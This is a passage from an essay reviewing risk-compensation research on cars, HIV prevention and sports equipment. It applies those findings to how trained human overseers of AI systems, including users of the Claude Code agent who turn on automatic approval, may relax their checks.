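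Forgetting by itself should return people to the level of those who never took the course, not make them worse. It could explain why Finnish drivers had as many accidents after skid training as before it, but it can't by itself explain the 23 per cent rise on Norwegian ice or the extra clicks in the first phishing study. The long gaps between emails in that study can't explain the extra clicks either. They may have been too long for a reminder to help, but forgetting a reminder doesn't make people click more.

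Training can do harm if skill fades before confidence does. Suppose a driver learns to correct a skid and so takes icy bends a little faster, but after a year can no longer correct one. If the driver still takes the bends at the higher speed, the course has made them less safe, even if it made them safer at first. Nobody seems to have followed both skill and confidence for long enough to show how often this happens. Gregersen tested the learners after one week, and the skiers in Montana answered within days.

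Confidence may fade too. Greene and colleagues describe interviews by Balent and colleagues with people who had taken a longer avalanche course. Those who had been out in the mountains since the course were less confident than those who had not, apparently because they had found the lessons hard to apply. The drivers in Maryland, who met few problems on the road, became more confident with practice.

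Ho and colleagues could look for both fading and overconfidence at the Californian hospital because every employee also had to take a general security course once a year, and people took it at different times. If the course protected them and then wore off, they should have failed more of the fake-email tests as the months went by. If it made them overconfident at first, they should have failed more tests soon after it. The researchers found neither pattern. People who had finished the course within the past month fell for the emails about as often as people who were more than a year out of date.

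## Seat belts, brakes and driving behaviour

Seat belts, brakes and airbags protect people without teaching them anything, so studies of them can show how people respond to protection itself. A training course, by contrast, may change people's knowledge, skill and confidence at once. Road researchers also have decades of death records, but they have drawn very different conclusions from them, partly because some of their methods are much weaker than others.

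### Peltzman's accident statistics

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without this equipment. But Peltzman's 1975 paper, whose abstract appears in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, concluded that other effects had offset the benefit almost completely. Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate".

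According to Vrolix, Peltzman used US accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate how the death rate depended on alcohol, young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a trend over time. Peltzman then used the years before the rules to project how many people would have died without them. Actual deaths were no lower than the projection, so the rules seemed to have saved no lives on balance. Pedestrian deaths and accidents that only damaged property had increased, as we would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks.

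This argument depends on an accurate projection. If 100 people died with the equipment and 120 would have died without it, an equation that underestimates the second number by a sixth would show no benefit. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. It also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and it built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how such trend models can be misused.

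Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, examined the assumptions, model and data and found Peltzman's conclusions unwarranted. Robertson found numerous errors, and the model failed to predict death rates even in the years before the regulations.

The "offsets" in Peltzman's abstract included both changes in driving behaviour and safer cars that some people would have bought without any rules. Because of those purchases, the rules would have added less safety than engineers assumed even if nobody drove differently. In a monograph from the same year, Peltzman described the evidence more mildly, as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

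Later researchers found that the rules had saved lives. In a 1984 study summarised by Vrolix, Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved in cars. Robertson's *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) relied less on long-term trends. It used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 and accounted for the vehicles' type and age. Robertson estimated that the rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths. Vehicles that met the standards were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

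### Newfoundland and Nova Scotia

A more direct approach is to watch how people drive before and after they start wearing belts. Lund and Zador did this in Canada for *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, comparing Newfoundland, which had just made belts compulsory, with Nova Scotia, which had not. The share of drivers wearing a belt rose from 16 to 77 per cent in Newfoundland and stayed about the same in Nova Scotia.

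Lund and Zador measured drivers' speeds, following distances, turns across oncoming traffic and behaviour at amber lights. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders became relatively slower on four-lane expressways, so if anything they drove more cautiously.

The comparison with Nova Scotia helps rule out causes that affected both provinces, such as a rise in fuel prices. But a small effect could have gone undetected, since only 61 per cent of Newfoundland's drivers changed their habits. If each of them had driven 5 km/h faster, the average speed would have risen by only about 3 km/h. The drivers who still refused to wear a belt may also have been those most inclined to take risks.

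Experiments have produced mixed results. Vrolix describes one by Janssen on a 105 km motorway route in the Netherlands, in which people who didn't normally wear a belt drove faster when they had to put one on. In a follow-up, new belt wearers drove faster and were more inclined to follow closely. In Streff and Geller's experiment, people drove go-karts faster after putting a belt on. But *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* describes a test-track study in which putting on a belt or taking it off made no consistent difference to speed. People in such experiments may guess that the researchers are studying the effect of the belt. Observing ordinary traffic avoids this problem.

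### Deaths outside the car

Drivers could become riskier in ways that roadside observers don't see, such as paying less attention. Many researchers have therefore looked at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt can't protect these people, so a rise in their deaths after a belt law could be due to worse driving.

Britain's seat belt law took effect in 1983. Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. They did not attribute these increases to the law, because something else might have changed at the same time. In the United States, Evans and Graham found about 8 per cent fewer deaths among car occupants. But in states with weaker enforcement, they also found 8.7 per cent more deaths among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent more among cyclists.

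These percentages make the harm to others look larger than it was. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) puts annual US deaths at roughly 35,000 inside cars and 5,000 outside them, so an 8 per cent fall inside cars would save 2,800 lives and an 8.7 per cent rise outside them would add 435 deaths. The added deaths would offset about 16 per cent of the lives saved. Belt laws would still be well worth having, though pedestrians might reasonably object to being put at greater risk for drivers' safety.

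Cohen and Einav doubted that the rise was real. Their data covered belt use in all 50 states and the District of Columbia for various years from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so a place may have both high belt use and many deaths without the belts causing the deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time, and then looked only at the part of the change in belt use that came from new laws. The table shows how the estimated effect of a 10 per cent rise in belt use depends on the method.

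| Method | Deaths inside cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | +1.1% | +1.5% |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Changes due to belt laws only | −1.3% | −0.4% |

In the simple comparison, seat belts appear to increase deaths both inside and outside cars, a result so hard to believe that it shows how misleading the method is. Cohen and Einav think this flaw explains why some earlier researchers, including Garbacz and Risa, found strong risk compensation. With the best of the three methods, belts save lives inside cars and have no reliable effect on deaths outside them.

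A finding of "no reliable effect" does not rule out a small one. The margin of error for the last figure in the table runs from a fall of about 2.7 per cent to a rise of about 1.9 per cent. Even a rise of 1.9 per cent would offset only about a fifth of the lives saved inside cars.

Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Anyone who took the official figure as the expected gain would calculate that 46 to 73 per cent of it had been offset, and might blame reckless driving. A more likely reason is that cautious people are quicker to obey a belt law. They have fewer crashes, so their belts save fewer lives than an average driver's would.

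### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can keep steering. They did well in tests, and *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* cites an estimate that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15 per cent of severe crashes.

Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested anti-lock brakes in ordinary traffic. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without them, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer car. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

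The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. According to Vrolix, their drivers also went faster, took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often forced others to act quickly to avoid a collision. This is strong evidence of risk compensation, because the drivers were assigned at random and the researchers measured how they drove as well as how often they crashed. Aschenbrenner and Biehl listed six ways drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

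The study is weaker evidence that drivers cancelled the whole benefit. Researchers would need about a thousand accidents in each group to detect a 12 per cent fall reliably, and one taxi fleet may not have had that many. Leonard Evans argued in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* that the extra crashes were milder than those the brakes had prevented, so the brakes would have reduced harm overall. But Vrolix describes a further year of data in which the two groups' accidents were equally severe.

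Taxi drivers may also respond more strongly than other drivers, because they earn more if they drive faster and they drive all day, which gives them time to learn what their brakes can do. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport for *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997). Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, and the others by 2.8 seconds, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. The two groups drove at similar speeds, though the traffic may have been too dense for drivers to choose their speed. The drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, so the Oslo result is best treated as supporting evidence for the Munich result.

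Larger studies of ordinary cars show that anti-lock brakes prevent some kinds of crash and are associated with more of others. Vrolix reports that, in five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 per cent less likely to run into the car ahead on wet roads, but 30 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. In Australia, cars with anti-lock brakes had fewer collisions with other vehicles, but their risk of running off the road was 36 per cent higher, and the total number of crashes was about the same. A US study of fatal crashes found that anti-lock brakes were associated with fewer deaths among people outside the car and more among people inside it.

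Some of the extra crashes have simpler causes than risk compensation. A car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit from behind by one that can't, however carefully the driver in front behaves. Some drivers also seem unable to benefit from anti-lock brakes. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with these brakes, even if they understood how the brakes worked. It suggested that younger men might be better able to press the pedal hard enough.

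An experiment by Grant and Smiley, described by Vrolix, comes closer to the effect of training. They had 81 Canadians drive cars with or without anti-lock brakes, and showed some of the drivers how much extra control the brakes gave. Those drivers then took curves faster, accelerated faster and pressed the brake pedal harder than drivers who hadn't seen the demonstration. The demonstration made them aware of a safety gain, and they gave up some of it by driving less cautiously. An AI oversight course that ends by showing people how much better they have become at catching errors might likewise lead them to accept more risk.

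### Racing drivers

Racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to respond to extra safety by driving faster, since going slightly faster can win them a race and a lot of money. Evans calculated that Indianapolis 500 drivers had historically died at 1,400 times the rate of ordinary drivers per mile. If ordinary American drivers died at that rate, more than 30 million would die each year.

This shows how much risk people will accept for a large enough reward, but not what they do when their cars become safer. To learn that, we would need to compare how the same drivers race, and how often they crash and get hurt, before and after their equipment changes.

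Evans doubted that ordinary driving follows the same logic. People leaving work wait for a slow lift and walk slowly to their cars, so they seem unlikely to accept a slightly higher chance of death to save a few seconds once they are driving. In one August survey in Kuwait, 30 per cent of car occupants were driving around in the air conditioning with no particular destination.

A company racing its competitors to automate a service is probably more like a racing driver than like someone driving home. A hospital radiologist may have less reason to hurry, especially if nobody rewards them for finishing early. The same training course could therefore lead to more risk at the company than at the hospital.

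A racing licence is also the closest thing drivers have to a certificate of advanced skill. Williams and O'Neill found that people with a national competition licence from the Sports Car Club of America crashed more often on ordinary roads than similar drivers without one. They may have taken more risks because they were more skilled. But people who enjoy risk are more likely to take up racing, and Evans points out that the licence holders might have crashed even more without their extra skill.

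### How much safety drivers give back

Summaries of the road research often put the usual offset at less than half. This is a rough generalisation from studies of different safety measures, and the offset varies too much between them for one number to be very useful.

*An empirical test of the offset hypothesis* (Sen, 2001) gives a good estimate of the offset for seat belts. Canadian provinces introduced belt laws at different times, so Sen could compare them with each other as well as over time. The increase in belt use should have cut driver deaths by 29 per cent. Deaths fell by 21 per cent, so about 28 per cent of the expected reduction (8 ÷ 29) was offset.

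That figure depends heavily on the expected fall in deaths. The offset would be 16 per cent if belts should have prevented only 25 per cent of deaths, and 36 per cent if they should have prevented 33 per cent. Part of the gap may again exist because cautious people were the first to obey the law. Evans, who tried to allow for this, put the offset for belt laws between 10 per cent and *minus* 20 per cent. A negative offset means drivers became more careful, perhaps because fastening a belt reminded them they could crash.

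From these studies, a reasonable range for the offset from seat belts is zero to about 30 per cent. The offset is probably larger for changes that drivers can feel. Evans and Herman sat people in a stationary car and asked them to cross in front of an oncoming one at the last moment they were willing to. A car that accelerated faster gave them an extra half second of safety margin, but they waited 0.37 seconds longer before crossing, which used up 74 per cent of it. The test covered only one manoeuvre, and nobody crashed. In the Munich study, the offset in the number of accidents was about 100 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

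Offsets can also exceed 100 per cent. Herms compared 400 marked pedestrian crossings with 400 unmarked ones over five years. Drivers hit 177 people at the marked crossings and 31 at the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but even after adjusting for this, pedestrians were about twice as likely to be hit there. Evans thought the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. Alternatively, children and older people, who are at greater risk, may prefer marked crossings. If Evans is right, the paint had an effect similar to that of a certificate that reassures a manager without improving oversight.

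Offsets this varied make it hard to defend Wilde's idea that people always return to the same level of risk. The long-term record is also evidence against it, since Americans were about ten times as likely to die on the road per mile travelled in 1921 as in 1988.

### What drivers notice

Evans reviewed 24 comparisons of expected and actual changes in safety, and the results mostly fit what Hedlund and Elvik predicted about brakes and airbags. Drivers nearly always responded to changes they could feel on the road. Evans found little sign of a response to measures that only make a crash less deadly, and none to measures drivers didn't know about, such as reinforced doors.

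One explanation is that people respond more to how likely something bad is than to how bad it would be. The risk of a small fine slows drivers more than the risk of death does, because death seems remote. Drivers can also become more careful if they feel in danger. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, road deaths dropped sharply, and accident rates took about a year to return to their old level as people got used to the change.

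There are exceptions to this pattern. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found that injury insurance claims for cars newly fitted with airbags rose relative to those for other cars. They took this as a sign of more aggressive driving, but people who expected to crash may have been keener to buy a car with an airbag. Sagberg and colleagues observed drivers in Oslo and found evidence of compensation for brakes but not for airbags.

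Drivers notice street lighting and may well speed up because of it. Even so, Vrolix cites a review in which lighting a dark road cut fatal accidents at night by 64 per cent on average. If a measure does enough good, people can take more risks in response and still be much safer.

Training can resemble brakes or airbags, depending on what it improves. If a course teaches radiologists to check an AI's reports faster, they will notice the difference every day and may soon feel able to take on more reports. If it teaches them to spot a rare kind of bleed that the AI tends to miss, they may not need the skill for months and have little reason to change how they work in the meantime.

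## Risk compensation in medicine and sport

Road researchers often have good data on crashes or on how people drove, but not both. Medical researchers can get both more easily. They can give a protective drug to a random half of a group, ask everyone how they behave, and test their blood to see who caught the disease. Such trials suggest that people can take more risks and still come to much less harm. The evidence from sport is weaker, because it comes mostly from comparing people who choose to wear a helmet with people who don't.

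### A pill that prevents HIV

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It doesn't prevent other sexually transmitted infections, such as gonorrhoea and chlamydia. When PrEP was new, many people worried that users would stop using condoms, and that this could spread those infections and undo some of the protection against HIV.

McCormack, Dunn and colleagues tested this in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (2016). They enrolled 544 men who have sex with men at 13 English clinics, all of whom had recently had sex without a condom. Half, chosen at random, could start PrEP at once and the other half after a year, and everyone knew which group they were in. The table compares the groups before the second group started PrEP.

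| | PrEP at once | PrEP after a year |
|---|---|---|
| New HIV infections per 100 men per year | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| Receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in 90 days | 21% | 12% |
| Caught a bacterial sexually transmitted infection | 57% | 50% |
| Average number of tests for such infections | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Some of the men on PrEP in McCormack and colleagues' trial seem to have taken more sexual risks, but their group had 86 per cent fewer HIV infections than the comparison group. Only three of them tested positive for HIV. One had probably caught it before he started the drug, and the other two had not collected any for many months. The men on PrEP also had slightly more of the other sexually transmitted infections, but they went to the clinic more often and so had more tests. The difference nearly disappeared after adjustment for the number of tests. The evidence on behaviour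 is the weakest part of the trial because only 406 men answered the questionnaire at the end of the year. The two groups did not differ reliably in their total number of partners.

When a drug is this effective, riskier behaviour can undo little of its benefit. Suppose 100 men in a group would catch HIV without PrEP, and the drug blocks 99 per cent of infections. If the men respond by doubling their exposure, two of them catch HIV instead of one, and the offset is about 1 per cent. If the drug blocked only half of infections, the same doubling would raise infections from 50 back to 100, and the offset would be 100 per cent. So to tell how much harm a change in behaviour does, we also need to know how well the protection works.

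### Why a blinded trial can't find the effect

Most early trials of PrEP were blinded, so participants didn't know whether they had the drug or a placebo. Blinding is the best way to find out whether a drug works, but it can't reveal risk compensation. Both groups have the same beliefs about how well protected they are, so they should change their behaviour by the same amount. Comparing them will show no difference even if everyone has become more reckless. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) says that people often overlook this.

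Comparing the same people before and after they join a blinded trial doesn't solve the problem. Participants know their pill may be a placebo, which gives them a reason to stay careful, and trial staff keep advising them to reduce their risks.

Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013), in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, partly got around this problem. Twelve weeks into a blinded trial of 2,499 people, they asked participants which pill they thought they were taking. Of those who answered, 553 believed they had the drug, 223 believed they had the placebo, and 1,429 didn't know. People who thought they had the drug did not start taking more risks than those who thought they had the placebo. They had reported more partners in the three months before their first pill (12.8 on average, against 7.7). If Marcus and colleagues had asked about partners only during the trial,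 they might have attributed this existing difference to the drug.

Dunn and Glidden point out that most participants did not guess at all, and that nobody yet knew how well PrEP worked. A person who suspects they are taking a drug that may not help has little reason to feel safe.

People in an open-label trial, such as the English one, know what they are taking. Confidence in the drug may have made some men in the English trial less careful, but it probably also made more of them take it properly. HIV infections fell by 86 per cent in that trial, more than in any placebo-controlled trial. The fall was 44 per cent in the one that Marcus and colleagues analysed.

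Reviews of PrEP have disagreed partly because they included different kinds of trial. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes a review of 18 studies that found no link between PrEP and sexual risk-taking, but most of those studies could have missed a link because participants knew they might be taking a placebo. Trials of AI-trained doctors have a similar limitation.

### More risk, but how much more harm?

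*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviews 17 open-label studies and excludes blinded trials. The studies had 6,671 participants, nearly all of them men who have sex with men. Most of the studies that measured behaviour found some increase in sex without condoms. None found a reliable increase in the share of men who ever had sex without one, so the change seems to have come mainly from men who already sometimes went without condoms and then did so more often or with more partners.

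Eight of the studies counted infections other than HIV. The odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were 59 per cent higher with PrEP. The odds of being diagnosed with any of these infections were 24 per cent higher, which is just within what chance could explain. In studies that finished in 2016 or later, the increase was 47 per cent. That would fit risk compensation, because by then more people knew how well PrEP worked.

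Only one of the 17 studies was randomised, however, and people on PrEP get tested often, which can raise the number of infections diagnosed. Von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning risk compensation*, followed 1,326 people in and around Copenhagen before and after they started PrEP. Diagnoses of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis more than doubled, from 35 to 81 per 100 people per year, but the number of tests roughly tripled. After adjustment for testing and age, the increase in diagnoses was 35 per cent.

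The increase also began 10 to 20 weeks before people took their first pill. Von Schreeb and colleagues conclude that people seek out PrEP when they are already taking more risks. This is plausible, but in Denmark a recent infection is one way to qualify for PrEP, so we would expect a cluster of infections just before people start it. When the researchers left out the last six months before PrEP, the adjusted increase was 91 per cent instead of 35. Even if the pill didn't start these spells of risk-taking, it may have made them last longer, which the timing of the first infections can't rule out.

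*HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Does Not Increase Gonorrhea and Chlamydia Incidence* (Mesner, Jain and colleagues, 2025) followed 397 young Black and Hispanic men in Los Angeles. It dealt with the testing problem by testing all of them every six months, whether or not they took PrEP. While on PrEP, the men reported 2.5 more partners without condoms every six months, but they did not catch gonorrhoea or chlamydia more often. The best estimate was a 25 per cent fall, with a margin of error from a 55 per cent fall to a 27 per cent rise. Men on PrEP were more likely to get tested elsewhere as well. Early treatment may have stopped infections from spreading, but the study could also have missed infections that another clinic found and cured between visits.

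Sex workers have an unusually strong motive to compensate, because clients pay more for sex without a condom. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to an early or a later referral for PrEP. Three to eight months after the early referrals, the women who received them were 11 percentage points *more* likely than the others to say that they had used a condom with each of their last three clients. The clinic may have given them condoms and advice as well as pills. But only 308 women remained in the analysis, and they may have told interviewers what they thought a clinic would like to hear. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* checked women's reports against traces of semen in their bodies, and neither measure showed a trend towards more unprotected sex.

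People who don't take PrEP may also take more risks. *Risk compensation and STI incidence in PrEP programmes* mentions a study in which men who were not on PrEP used condoms less as more of the men around them started taking it. Condom use may have been falling for other reasons. But if PrEP was the cause, a study that compares users with non-users would miss part of the effect, because both groups had changed.

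### Circumcision and the HPV vaccine

Circumcision cuts a man's risk of catching HIV from a woman by more than half. Because this protection is only partial, riskier behaviour could cancel much more of it than it could with PrEP. Men know whether they have been circumcised, so even those in a randomised trial could respond by taking more risks.

*Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) combined 27 studies with 99,292 men, most of them in Africa. Circumcised men had 9 per cent lower odds of sex without a condom and 2 per cent higher odds of having several partners, but neither difference was statistically significant. The studies' results varied widely, and about two fifths of the studies were at high risk of bias. *Evidence that promotion of male circumcision did not lead to sexual risk compensation*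 (Shi, Li and Dushoff, 2017) reached a similar conclusion from surveys in ten African countries before and after campaigns to promote circumcision began.

Circumcision programmes usually came with free condoms and lessons on safer sex, so these results reflect the combined effect of the operation and that support. In the studies that followed men over time, the odds of sex without a condom were 5 per cent lower among circumcised men after six months but 12 per cent higher after two years or more. Both differences could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues suggest that the effect of the lessons may have worn off, and they recommend that sexual health education continue after the operation.

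*A comparison of sexual risk behaviours and HIV seroprevalence* used Ugandan national surveys from 2004 and 2011. Circumcised men reported more of almost every risky behaviour than uncircumcised men but were less likely to have HIV. Between the two surveys, condom use outside marriage fell among circumcised men but not among uncircumcised men. This could be risk compensation, since more men knew by 2011 that circumcision protects against HIV, but most of the difference in behaviour already existed in 2004.

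Women may also respond to a protection that men have. According to *Understanding the Evolving Role of Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision*, some studies suggest that women who know that circumcision prevents HIV see less risk and use condoms less. These women resemble a manager who relaxes because the staff have taken a course. They may also misjudge how much male circumcision protects them.

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, raised a similar fear that vaccinated girls would have sex earlier or with more partners. Cochrane's 2025 review, *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, concludes with moderate certainty that vaccination probably doesn't increase sexual activity, judging by how many girls caught other sexually transmitted infections. Some individual studies could hardly have detected a change. In one study of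 about 1,400 girls, chlamydia was an estimated 32 per cent less common among the vaccinated, but the margin of error ran from 94 per cent less common to nearly eight times as common.

A Dutch study shows why simply comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated girls can mislead. *Changes in (risk) behavior and HPV knowledge among Dutch girls* followed 2,989 girls aged 16 and 17. The vaccinated girls were more likely to be sexually active and less likely to use condoms with a steady boyfriend, but they'd had slightly fewer partners. They were also more likely to drink alcohol and use contraceptives. The vaccine can't plausibly have caused the drinking, so the two groups probably already differed in other ways. Contraceptive use may also help explain the lower condom use, since a girl on the pill has less need of a condom to avoid pregnancy.

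If compensation is real, it makes sense that the signs of it are strongest for PrEP, because users take a pill every day against a disease that many of them fear. A teenager who was vaccinated years ago against a cancer that might come decades later has much less to respond to.

### Ski helmets

Studies comparing the speeds of skiers with and without helmets have had conflicting results. Some found that helmet wearers skied faster on average, but *Factors Associated with the Perception of Speed among Recreational Skiers* measured speeds on the slope and found no reliable effect of helmets. Men skied 10 km/h faster than women, and skilled skiers and self-described risk-takers were about 8 km/h faster than the rest.

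Neither result shows much about how wearing a helmet changes someone's behaviour. Suppose helmets have no effect on speed, and a slope has equal numbers of fast skiers, who go at 50 km/h, and slow ones, who go at 40. If 80 per cent of the fast skiers and 20 per cent of the slow ones wear helmets, the wearers will average 48 km/h and the others 42, so helmets will seem to add 6 km/h. They will seem to slow people down if it is the slow, cautious skiers who wear them more.

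Who wears a helmet has also changed over time. According to *The Influence of Protective Headgear on the Visual Field of Recreational-Level Skiers*, 16 to 25 per cent of recreational skiers wore one in the winter of 2002–03, and 73 to 89 per cent did eleven years later. The early wearers were a minority who had gone out of their way to buy a helmet, but by the later period it was unusual not to wear one. So two equally careful studies could get opposite results just because they took place ten years apart.

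Injury records are more encouraging. *Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* cites research on the winters from 1995–96 to 2011–12, when helmet use rose from 8 to 84 per cent. Head injuries became 62 per cent less common, and potentially severe ones 67 per cent. Other things changed in those years, but if helmets led skiers to take more risks, those risks offset only part of the protection to their heads. Skiers could still have injured other parts of their bodies more often.

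Deaths do not seem to have fallen in the same way, and one reason may be that helmets have limits their wearers don't think about. The American standard for snow-sports helmets tests them at an impact speed of 22.3 km/h. *Injury prevention*, a study of snowboarders' speeds, found that even the less skilled averaged 31.5 km/h. A head that hit a tree at that speed would carry twice the energy of the test. Many falls are gentler because the head hits the snow at an angle, but wearers may be relying on their helmets in crashes more severe than the test.

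### Cyclists with and without helmets

Having the same people ride with and without a helmet avoids the problem of self-selection. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) did this with 35 volunteers on a 400-metre downhill stretch. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while the others rode at the same speed either way.

The riders who didn't usually wear helmets are the better comparison for a new safety measure, and putting one on didn't make them faster. They may need to get used to a protection before they rely on it. Supporters of risk compensation can point to the regular wearers, who slowed down without their helmets, but they may have done so simply because riding bareheaded felt strange. To test these explanations, researchers would have to give helmets to people who don't have them and measure their speed again after a few months.

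Gamble and Walker (2016) tested whether wearing a helmet makes people take more risks that it can't protect them from. They had 80 adults play a computer game in which each pump of a balloon earned more but could burst it. Half wore a bicycle helmet and half a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker in place. The people in helmets took more risks. Schmidt and colleagues (2019) used a different gambling game and found that helmet wearers did not take more risks overall, although they seemed to pay less attention to how risky each option was. If the first result holds up, it would mean that a general feeling of safety can affect unrelated decisions. This differs from risk compensation in the usual sense, because a helmet doesn't reduce the loss from a burst balloon.

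The literature as a whole offers little support for the idea. Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of cycle helmets and risky behaviour. Eighteen found no evidence that helmet wearers took more risks, three had mixed results, and the two that supported risk compensation came from the same laboratory. Many of the studies found that wearers rode more safely, though this again may only mean that careful people buy helmets.

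Drivers may respond to a cyclist's helmet as well. Walker recorded about 2,500 vehicles overtaking a cyclist in England and found that they passed 8.5 cm closer when the cyclist wore a helmet. The average gap was 1.2 to 1.3 metres. Olivier reanalysed the data and argued that the difference didn't matter for safety, because the gaps were still more than a metre. Walker disagreed. If the effect is real, the drivers took slightly more risk with someone else's safety because that person looked protected.

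### Skydiving

According to a skydiving rule usually attributed to the equipment designer Bill Booth, jumpers will use every improvement in their gear to take more chances, so just as many of them will die. Their equipment became much more reliable, and one device opens the reserve parachute automatically if the jumper hasn't opened a parachute in time. Meanwhile, many jumpers switched to small canopies that fly much faster, and some died making fast turns close to the ground. In a review of American deaths in 2012, most of the landing accidents involved small, heavily loaded canopies.

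The two trends coincided, but that doesn't prove one caused the other. Designers had learned to make faster canopies, and jumpers might have bought them anyway because they are fun to fly. The rule has also not held up well as a prediction, because American deaths per jump have fallen a great deal since 2000. It does describe how risk can shift from one kind of accident to another, since an automatic device protects a jumper who fails to open a parachute but not one who flies a working parachute into the ground.

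### From patients and athletes to AI overseers

Patients and athletes mostly risk their own bodies, while overseers mostly risk other people. Even a man who stops using condoms while on PrEP exposes himself as well as his partners to other infections. The cases closest to an overseer's position are those where one person takes less care and another bears the risk, as when drivers passed helmeted cyclists more closely, but these findings are among the most disputed in the literature. We therefore can't tell from research on patients and athletes whether overseers would compensate more or less than they do.

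The comparison with PrEP is more useful for working out what would happen if overseers did compensate. PrEP blocks nearly all HIV infections, so extra exposure does little harm. The radiologists' course in the hospital example is more like a drug that blocks only half of infections, so doubling the AI's workload cancels the course's benefit.

PrEP also keeps working when its users drop other precautions, such as condoms, because the drug is still in their blood. A radiologist's training, however, doesn't help with reports that nobody reads. The reassuring results from HIV prevention are therefore a poor guide to AI oversight, even though they come from some of the best studies of risk compensation.

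The design of those studies is easier to borrow. Researchers could randomly divide overseers into three groups. One would take a real course, one would get an equally impressive certificate for a course that doesn't help them spot errors, and one would get nothing. If the second group asked for fewer checks than the third, feeling trained would be the likely cause, since their skill hadn't changed. Any difference between the first two groups would come from what the real course taught. The overseers would have to work on old cases with known answers, because no hospital should rely on the second group to protect real patients.

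## Records from AI systems in use

Companies that run AI agents already record some of what such a trial would measure, such as which permissions people grant and when they step in. These records cover far more people than any trial, and those people are doing real work. But nobody assigned them to training at random, and the records rarely show whether they were trained. Accident investigations cover a single organisation, but they can reveal why its managers removed a check.

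### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise the agent as they gain experience. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share passed 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions.

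More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

One interpretation is that programmers become more tolerant with experience and stop checking an agent's actions after seeing hundreds of harmless ones. Anthropic prefers another, that users change how they supervise. Users who approve each action in advance rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and step in.

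The rise in interruptions fits Anthropic's reading, but it doesn't show that experienced users watch as closely as they should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when they don't. If automatic approval then grows from 20 to 40 per cent of turns, interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent, even though people are just as watchful as before. The total would also be 9 per cent if experienced users interrupted 3 per cent of the turns they approved step by step and only 18 per cent of the rest, which would mean they were watching less closely where nothing else stops the agent. Anthropic could check this by comparing new and experienced users in automatically approved sessions only.

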